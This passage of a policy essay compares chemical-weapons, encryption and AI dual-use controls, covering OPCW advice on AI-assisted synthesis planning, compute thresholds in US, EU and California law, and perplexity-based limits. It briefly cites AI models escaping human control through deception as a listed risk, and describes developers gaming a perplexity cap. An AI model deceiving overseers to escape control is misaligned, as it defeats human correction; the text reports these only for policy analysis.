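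In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty took effect. The entries cover Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, and they came into force in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Some describe whole families of related chemicals, so a chemist cannot avoid the controls by slightly changing one molecule.

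The attack was already illegal, but the additions gave governments and inspectors practical duties. A government must now declare any facility that makes the listed agents, and the OPCW can inspect it. The agents count towards the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that a state may hold, and members may not trade them with non-members.

The update therefore mattered for detection, but it came late and did not provide the knowledge that inspectors need. The OPCW's advisers on AI reported in 2026 that there was still little public information on the new entries, which makes it harder to choose the right detectors and protective equipment.

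### What the OPCW's advisers found about AI

The advisers, a temporary group of 15 experts from science and industry, worked through 2025 and published their final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. They conclude that AI already affects the Convention, mainly by weakening the link between dangerous work and the physical signs that inspectors look for.

Part of their concern is software that plans chemical synthesis. A chemist gives the program a target molecule, and it works backwards to simpler starting materials, using patterns learned from large databases of reactions. Companies use such programs to find cheaper or cleaner ways of making drugs. The same method could suggest a route to a weapons agent that avoids every precursor on the schedules, so nobody would have to declare the ingredients. The group calls such routes "blind spots" and adds that thousands of chemicals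 outside the current controls resemble known agents and might be as lethal.

A new molecule or a new route doesn't escape the ban, because Article II covers a toxic chemical however it is made and a precursor at any stage of production. The gap is in the schedules, which describe the agents and routes their drafters knew about. The group notes that illicit production has always required practical skill, materials and equipment as well as a plan. Experiments are needed to show how much AI helps with those other requirements.

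Cloud laboratories could reduce some of these obstacles. A customer sends instructions over the internet, and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The group cites a count of 15 organisations that offer this. Customers may never buy chemicals or equipment themselves, so monitoring purchases would miss some misuse. The group thinks signs of misuse will increasingly be digital, such as unusual patterns of requests to a synthesis program or sensitive requests sent through an anonymous connection.

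The report makes 16 recommendations. Several are about misuse:

- The OPCW should keep a current list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check, and make those companies aware of the risks.
- It should draw up a list of signs of AI misuse for national authorities.
- It should monitor automated laboratories and build up the expertise to assess them.
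- It should explore using AI itself to map the chemicals around known agents and to find routes that rely on unlisted materials, before somebody else does.

The list of companies would cover makers of specialised chemistry software. The group mentions developers of general-purpose models mostly as partners for dialogue, although it notes the worry in the AI industry that such models may make chemical weapons easier to design.

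Half of the recommendations deal with the OPCW's own use of AI. About 90 states submit declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting, which staff have to type in by hand. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. As a result, the OPCW lacks the structured data it would need to find anomalies easily, such as a mismatch between one country's declared exports and another's declared imports. The group therefore wants software to extract the data and experts to check every record.

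The group says that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI but could contribute to standards that others write. The group does not propose a purpose rule for AI or any change to Article II.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Writers disagree about whether the Convention is a good precedent for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model that works even where harmful uses are hard to tell from legitimate ones. A Hoover Institution essay draws more of a contrast between chemical weapons and AI, because governments could clearly identify and ban chemical agents, while AI is a collection of technologies with many civilian uses.

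The Hoover essay's contrast fits nerve agents but not chlorine, which governments restrict by purpose because they could never ban it outright. The Convention is a precedent for restricting by purpose. The other paper seems too optimistic about detection, given what happened in Syria.

A legislature could write a purpose rule for AI in one sentence, making it illegal to develop, hold or supply a model for use in an attack. Enforcing the rule would be harder, because officials judge a chemical's purpose largely from physical evidence: how much there is, where it is and what is next to it.

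Quantity is the hardest of these to replace. Moving a tonne of a chemical doesn't create more of it, and an attacker uses it up. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, anyone who gets access to model weights can copy them without the physical limits that apply to nuclear material. One copy is enough for a company's ordinary business or for an attack, so no amount is suspicious in itself. A provider of hosted access can count a customer's requests, but a few harmful requests may matter more than a million harmless ones.

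The test of types works for some models. The type of a small model trained only to design toxic molecules is good evidence of its purpose, much as it is for half a tonne of nerve agent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that states could restrict military models by limiting training data, such as data about weapons, but warns that narrow applications may need too little computing power for anyone to notice. The type of a general-purpose model is not useful evidence of its purpose, because it fits nearly every permitted purpose.

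AI does have facilities to inspect, and governments could require the owners of large data centres to declare them and admit inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows this idea from the Convention and would concentrate most AI chips in declared sites. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and whether they were running, but they would also need access to the software and its records to learn what a model was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and close monitoring of that centre. Neither arrangement helps once a developer has published the weights.

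Evidence of intent depends even more on how people get the model. A provider of hosted access can watch how customers use the model, so in some ways it has better evidence than a chemical supplier. It may also keep records that investigators can use later, much as the OPCW's team used the cylinder from Kafr Zeita. If the attacker downloaded the model, the only records may be on the attacker's computer, and the weapon may not carry any trace of the software that helped make it. Investigators would then have to rely on informants, interviews and seized equipment, as they do for many other crimes.

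*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and concludes that verification is essential. Its contrasting case is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has a purpose test much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's but no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of the biological convention until defectors exposed it. The lack of inspectors may not fully explain this, because biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. The United States rejected one proposal for verification partly to protect companies' proprietary information, and AI developers are likely to raise the same objection.

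The chemical industry had similar secrets and accepted inspection under rules that limit what inspectors can see. AI inspectors would also need a way to judge what a model can do, and CFG doubts that the existing chemical and biological agreements could assess such a general technology. For now, the provider of a hosted model is usually the only party that can notice a harmful purpose in time to act on it.

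## The case for regulating uses instead of general models

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of chlorine to treat water but prohibits its use as a weapon. Some writers on AI policy want the law to treat general-purpose models similarly, by regulating how people use them rather than the models themselves. They think the label "dual-use item" is almost useless to a regulator, because so much useful software would fit it.

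Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly all uses of a general-purpose model are legitimate, and the harmful ones have little in common with one another.
2. Nothing about the model itself, such as its size or the way its developer trained it, shows what a particular person will do with it.
3. A control on an item can separate harmful cases from harmless ones only if the item itself differs between them.
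4. A control on general-purpose models will therefore fall mostly on legitimate users, and will miss people who do the same harm with a model outside the definition.
5. Regulators can see differences between uses, between users, and between the systems around a model, such as a hospital's network or a laboratory's orders for DNA.
6. The law should therefore attach its duties to uses, users and surrounding systems.

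Export law already accepts part of this argument. Its "required" test excludes most basic algorithms because they have so many applications. People who worry a great deal about advanced AI also accept the point about generality. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that future systems may escape control and endanger the whole world. It also describes AI as an enabling technology whose risks come from how capabilities, institutions and infrastructure interact, whereas export rules and arms control developed around separate technologies.

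The argument's last step is its weakest. A control that mostly burdens innocent people can still be worth having if the rare harm it aims to prevent is terrible and nobody can stop it later. The conclusion therefore depends on how well rules about use would work.

### Why a general model is a poor target

The most detailed legal case is *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), which identifies four differences between general-purpose models and task-specific systems, such as software that scores loan applicants.

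A general-purpose model is a poor regulatory target because its uses raise problems too different for a single legal objective to cover. Task-specific systems mostly help people make decisions, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency whether they screen tenants, borrowers or job applicants, and one law can sensibly cover them all. A general-purpose model can screen tenants too, but it can also write stories that are unsuitable for the children they are meant for, legal documents that contain invented facts, and computer code that has security flaws.

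These applications share only the technical properties of the model, such as its size and the computation used to train it. These properties appeal to regulators because they are easy to measure, but they are a poor guide to harm. A compute threshold could cover a climate model and exempt a small bot that spreads misinformation. Wang and colleagues call rules based on such properties "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

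Technical definitions also encourage people to switch to methods they don't cover. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and still got crops with commercially useful traits. These plants may be as risky as the ones the law covered, or riskier.

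A specific use is easier to test than a general-purpose model. An evaluator can test a loan-scoring system on past loans whose outcomes are known, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. For a general-purpose model, evaluators use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning, which may not predict how the model performs in a real job. Instructions and fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour after testing. For these reasons, Wang and colleagues criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm.

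That criticism is more convincing for some harms than for others. Nobody can tell whether a model will discriminate against tenants without knowing how a landlord will use it. But an evaluator can ask a model to break into a test network and see whether it succeeds, without knowing anything about future customers.

General-purpose models also raise problems that task-specific systems mostly did not, including copyright, libel, cloned voices and help with weapons. Each has its own body of law and experts. Courts have spent decades working out what counts as copying, while officials who deal with biological weapons control materials and act on precaution. Legislators writing a single AI statute could easily ignore what both groups know.

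Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds it into an application. The law usually holds people liable only for harm they could foresee, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned by phone. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court may struggle to decide whose work caused the harm. Wang and colleagues do not want to excuse the original developers, who are few and keep control of the systems they release.

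They recommend that regulators normally target applications and their consequences, and use technical triggers, such as compute thresholds, only as a last resort. They also recommend that regulators study the whole "risk chain", the series of steps that leads from an intention to a harm.

To make a biological weapon, an attacker has to turn an idea into a genome sequence on a computer, then into a live organism, and then grow, test and release it. Each step takes knowledge, money, materials or equipment. A regulator would work out which of these barriers existing law relies on and which of those AI weakens. If AI supplies knowledge but the attacker still needs a laboratory, the regulator can screen orders for DNA, license researchers who handle dangerous organisms and tighten laboratory security. These measures could still miss a route that uses uncontrolled materials, which is the gap that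 the OPCW's advisers feared for chemicals.

The last-resort exception applies when a rule about use is impractical, when the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and when the benefits of a technical rule outweigh its drawbacks. Wang and colleagues think catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, may call for such a rule. Their paper is therefore a strong argument against a single law for all the harms of general-purpose models, but a much weaker argument against a control aimed at biological weapons.

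### Electricity and limits on particular weapons

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that a complete ban on military AI is unworkable. They compare AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which also have many civilian uses. AI is widely available, and engineers in private companies and research organisations do most of the work on it.

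Lamberth and Scharre still think states could ban particular military uses if everyone knows exactly what the ban covers and can check that others comply. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are precedents, since they forbid the weapons but not the underlying technology. Inspectors could visit military sites, or states could limit features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight and payload. They also suggest restricting computing hardware, which would control the technology's inputs rather than its uses.

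The comparison with electricity only partly supports the case for regulating uses, because a capable model may need only a few instructions to do something harmful. In that case, a regulator may have no separate machine to inspect.

Partial bans also have a mixed record. According to Lamberth and Scharre, states have generally kept to complete bans in wartime better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. At the start of the Second World War, Germany and Britain both limited their bombing to military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and all attempts at restraint ended.

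A rule that let AI choose targets in some places but not others could break down in the same way. Banning a whole application would be simpler, but states seldom give up a weapon they find very useful. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to complicated limits on missiles, but only two governments had to agree, and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

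Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for protecting society instead of restricting models. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out their general view and compares AI with electricity and the internet. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) addresses government restrictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both.

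Nonproliferation means stopping a dangerous capability from spreading. It has partly worked for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or a similar material that is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. The main training methods are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. (Advanced chips may be a bottleneck of a kind, because training the largest models takes so many of them.)

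A government that still insisted on nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and then hosted access as well. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would also limit researchers' movement between countries. They also think the strategy is brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

They accept some restrictions. For example, they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild step that could give defenders more time. But they ask for a stronger justification when a measure acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

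Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, software companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested their products automatically, issued patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws, all without governments rationing computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

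Language models fit this pattern less well. A fuzzer finds a fault, but a person usually has to work out how to exploit it. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes Anthropic's Mythos model as able to find faults and exploit them. The Stimson Center still considers current restrictions on access excessive. It argues that they concentrate power in a few companies and distract from hardening networks, though it accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the solution.

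Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition hurt people. Teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action on security might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk this time. They want experts to use AI to test their systems for weaknesses, with rewards for outsiders who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials and trials in which trusted experts try to defeat these safeguards.

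The case for resilience does not depend on slow adoption, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for a company to reorganise around it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the 2025 essay largely over the pace of change, predicting much faster change and denying that advanced AI will spread slowly or that its progress has strict speed limits. Its complaint that the essay sets aside speculative and distant risks is more damaging to the case for resilience, since defences against those risks also take time to build.

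The later work relies even less on the assumption that progress will be slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions unchanged. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". If they are right that strong models will be everywhere, hospitals and utilities need better defences whatever happens to export controls.

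### How the United States gave up most controls on encryption

Supporters of this view often point to encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the United States treated most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. Officials feared that strong encryption would let criminals and foreign governments evade wiretaps.

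In practice, they mainly approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. Netscape offered foreigners a version of its early web browser with weaker encryption than the one it sold at home. In 1995 a French student broke the weaker encryption in eight days by trying keys on spare computers.

By then, stronger encryption software was already available abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years under the Arms Export Control Act, then dropped the case without charges. In 1993 the government also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let federal agencies keep copies of the keys, and few customers wanted it.

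Under these rules, officials let a textbook with encryption code printed in it leave the country freely but required a licence for a disk with the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated it. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did.

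President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list in 1996. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products of any strength to most of the world after a single review. It also let programmers post public source code online if they notified the government. Kapoor and Narayanan credit both the courts and the executive branch for relaxing the controls, and note that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

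Some controls on encryption remain, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list exempts products that the public can buy without restriction. Officials who once judged a product by the strength of its encryption now base their decision partly on how widely it is sold.

The controls failed mainly because encryption was easy to write and copy. One programmer could write a strong program from published mathematics, and protesters printed the code for one algorithm on a T-shirt. Foreign companies could sell similar products, so determined buyers went elsewhere and American firms lost business. Banks and shops also needed encryption to protect their customers. Frontier models, the most capable available, resemble encryption in some of these ways but not others.

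| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One programmer could afford to write it | Very expensive to train | Expensive to train, cheap to copy |
| Makers | Many, in several countries | A few large developers | Few developers, but anyone can share copies |
| Where it runs | On the user's computer | On the provider's servers | On the user's own or rented computers |
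| Maker's control after release | None over existing copies | Can monitor or refuse customers | None over existing copies |

The comparison with PGP is imperfect because general models are easier to regulate. Wang and colleagues report that training a large general-purpose model takes about 100 times as much computing power as earlier systems did, and that only a few companies supply such models. A government can regulate a few companies much more easily than thousands of programmers. Hosting matters even more, because the provider of a hosted model can cut off a customer at any time, which Zimmermann could not do with PGP.

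Encryption is therefore a good precedent for models whose weights are public, but not for models that stay on a provider's servers. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights, because people can't read them the way programmers read source code. But defenders need capable models to find flaws in their own software, just as banks needed encryption, so a broad restriction could make some of the people it is meant to protect less safe.

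### Late rules, hidden misuse and harm that nobody can repair

Critics object that rules about use come too late, because a legislature may not recognise a new kind of misuse until many people have the model, and then needs months or years to respond. Supporters can answer that fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tools people use. Screening DNA orders can also begin before a new model is released, and it helps against attackers who don't use AI.

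But governments have been slow to take these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government has a poor record of providing them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem. That strengthens the case for resilience, but it does not show that governments will pay for it in time.

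Covert misuse is harder to address, because a rule against harmful use may not affect someone with a downloaded model until after an attack. The Educated Guesswork blog post *AI Security Policy* expresses doubt that anyone can stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can turn to open models and the safeguards on hosted models are only modestly effective. This is an argument against controls on models as well as rules about use.

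Supporters of use-based rules would look for misuse at the point where an attacker needs something from someone else. A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order even if it knows nothing about the software used to prepare it. This works best for biological weapons, since an attacker has to obtain physical materials. In a cyberattack, the first sign may be the intrusion itself, and the victim has to depend on patches, monitoring and backups.

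The most serious objection is that some harms cannot be repaired. Punishing the person who released a new pathogen would do nothing for its victims. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success might kill thousands or millions. She also accepts that current defences cannot reliably prevent such attacks.

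Toner still rejects strict nonproliferation as ineffective and harmful to freedom. She mainly criticises a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. She considers a strategy centred on resilience better, though also imperfect. That judgement depends on how long restrictions would delay an attacker.

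Few of these writers would give up all controls on models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends adaptation to complement limits on what models can do. Wang and colleagues allow technical rules when waiting for evidence of harm could be disastrous. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but only if hospitals, utilities and software companies use the delay to fix their systems.

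## The case that broad definitions dilute dual-use controls

Some people accept that governments should restrict a few dangerous AI systems but think current definitions pick out the wrong ones. They argue that a control based on generality covers many models that are unlikely to be badly misused, so companies and officials spend their time on those. They add that it leaves out narrow tools, such as a model trained only on the genetic sequences of viruses. *The LLM Mirage* makes this complaint about targeting and cyber tools, and CFG points out that small, specialised models can already serve a particular military purpose, such as developing biological weapons.

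Supporters of this view would keep some controls on models, unlike people who want to regulate only uses, but they object to how the law defines those models. Their case depends on whether the definitions cover too much and miss too much, which is easiest to judge from the wording.

### Three legal definitions

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Lenhart, Adams and colleagues compare its definition with later ones in a 2026 guide from Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme. To meet it, a model had to be "trained on broad data", contain at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights) and be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". It also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples:

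- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- escaping human control through deception.

A model that could help with a nerve agent met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

A model's capabilities are hard to predict before it is built, so the order also based its requirement to report to the government on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the term still appears in Commerce Department proposals and in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

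The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, whether or not it is dangerous. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Developers of all these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter reporting for open-source models. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though enforcement is staged and the Commission has been under pressure to simplify the Act.

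California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

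The law is in force. Anyone who has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one, according to the National Law Review. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill sets no particular standard for the plans. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

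Of the three definitions, only the American one, which the United States has revoked, depended on whether a model could do anything dangerous. The European and Californian definitions are based on whether a model is general and how much computation went into it. Their reliance on these criteria is the strongest textual evidence for the dilution view.

The European rules also show how duties can extend to people who have nothing to do with weapons. Lenhart and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick's example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. The Act treats anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose as the provider of a high-risk system, so the school might have to carry out risk management and write documentation meant for software companies. The model's developer is better placed to do that work but cannot predict every use.

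### Four models under the three definitions

The table applies the definitions to four imaginary models. The training figures are invented.

| Model | US order (revoked) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier chatbot, 6 × 10^25 operations | May fit the definition, but below the reporting threshold | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Foundation model, but not a frontier model |
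| Older large chatbot, 2 × 10^26 | May fit the definition, and above the reporting threshold | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |
| Biological sequence model, 5 × 10^23 | Above the lower reporting threshold | Probably not general-purpose | Not covered |
| Image recogniser, 10^22 | Not covered | Not general-purpose, but some uses may count as high-risk | Not covered |

Suppose the new chatbot is much better than the older one at finding software flaws because its developer used better training methods. California would still require a transparency report only for the older model. The EU would treat them alike because both are well above its threshold.

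The biological model is the most serious omission. It produces DNA or protein sequences, so it fails the Commission's rough test, which requires a model to generate language, images or video. The Commission allows exceptions for models that turn out to be general, but a model that works only on sequences would not qualify. SB 53 excludes the biological model because its training data is not broad. Even the American definition of a dual-use foundation model would probably have excluded it for the same reason, but a separate threshold of 10^23 brought it under the reporting rules. Since the revocation, none of the three covers it.

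That lower threshold was well drafted because, like a good export list entry, it described something an outsider could check, the training data. But the word "primarily" was a weakness, because a developer could mix sequences with an equal amount of ordinary text and argue that the threshold no longer applied. The gap it left matters only to the extent that these tools help someone make a weapon, which has to be tested by experiment.

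The image recogniser falls outside all three definitions of a general model, and the Commission clearly meant to exclude such models. Its guidelines list models that transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music as examples that are too narrow to count as general, even when they exceed 10^23 operations. Most image recognisers are harmless, so this is usually the right result. But an army could use one to pick targets in satellite photographs, and the American export entry that described such software in 2020 has probably lapsed.

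Lenhart and colleagues list other gaps in SB 53. The law may not cover a small model "distilled" from a large one, meaning trained to imitate the large model's answers. It also may not cover several small models that work together, and it does not clearly count the computation a model uses to reason after release.

### How the compute threshold has aged

Legislators chose training compute because early research found that models trained with more of it tended to be more capable. The relationship held well enough to make 10^26 look like a reasonable marker for the most advanced models. (The US control on model weights of January 2025 used the same figure.)

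The threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer works well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training, so these models would still fall below the threshold under SB 53's wider way of counting. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold.

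Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone may miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

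David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27, 100 times as many, and the warning that smaller developers would bear costs their richer rivals can easily afford. Sacks had earlier written that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses this threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

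Both sides may be right. If some leading models take 10^27 operations to train and others take less than 10^26, a high threshold misses the efficient developers and a low one covers many companies with unremarkable products. Lenhart and colleagues add that a threshold may encourage developers to keep their models under it without making them safer.

Both errors get worse over time. Computing power gets cheaper and investment grows, so more developers cross a fixed threshold each year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 after 25 months and 10^24 after a little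 over four years. A legislature that lowered the threshold to keep up would also cover every older or less efficient model that used as much computation, regardless of what that model could do.

California at least expected the problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would still have to act on the advice.

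### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers slow the most advanced AI development by agreeing on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

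Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

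OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own systems that they had not seen in training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

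Perplexity has an important advantage over compute as a measure of AI models because it still shows how good a model has become when more efficient pretraining reduces the compute used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one candidate among several and quotes a commentator who prefers it to compute for this reason.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's measured loss by changing how they train or test it. And a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route. The figures below support the first objection and come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article. Higher scores on the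 capability index are better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores below o1 and o3 despite having the lowest loss of the four models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

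In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models. With perplexity held constant, their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov calls it far from certain that this carries over to the leading companies, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

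*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how a developer could manipulate a perplexity limit. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but there may be subtler ones.

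Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms under a cap and save them up, so progress could jump when somebody lifted or broke the cap. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay is useful and the standard could improve with experience. Each company now measures loss with its own code and data, a problem they think a third party could fairly easily solve by building a shared test text.

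Perplexity has a more basic limitation for dual-use controls. It measures general skill with text, so a good score doesn't show whether a model knows more about viruses or tax law. A model trained only on DNA would be very poor at predicting English or computer code, so any limit based on that skill would exempt it. This isn't a fair criticism of Pachocki's proposal, which was meant for pacing the whole field, but a legislator who replaced compute with perplexity would not close the existing gap for biological models.

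### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are meant only to select models for closer examination, not to identify the dangerous ones. A test or report then shows whether a selected model is a cause for concern.

Compute has advantages for that job. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, but they can measure perplexity and dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Under the Californian law, reviewers are to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Developers can apply a compute threshold early and simply, but outsiders find it harder to verify because most laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons.

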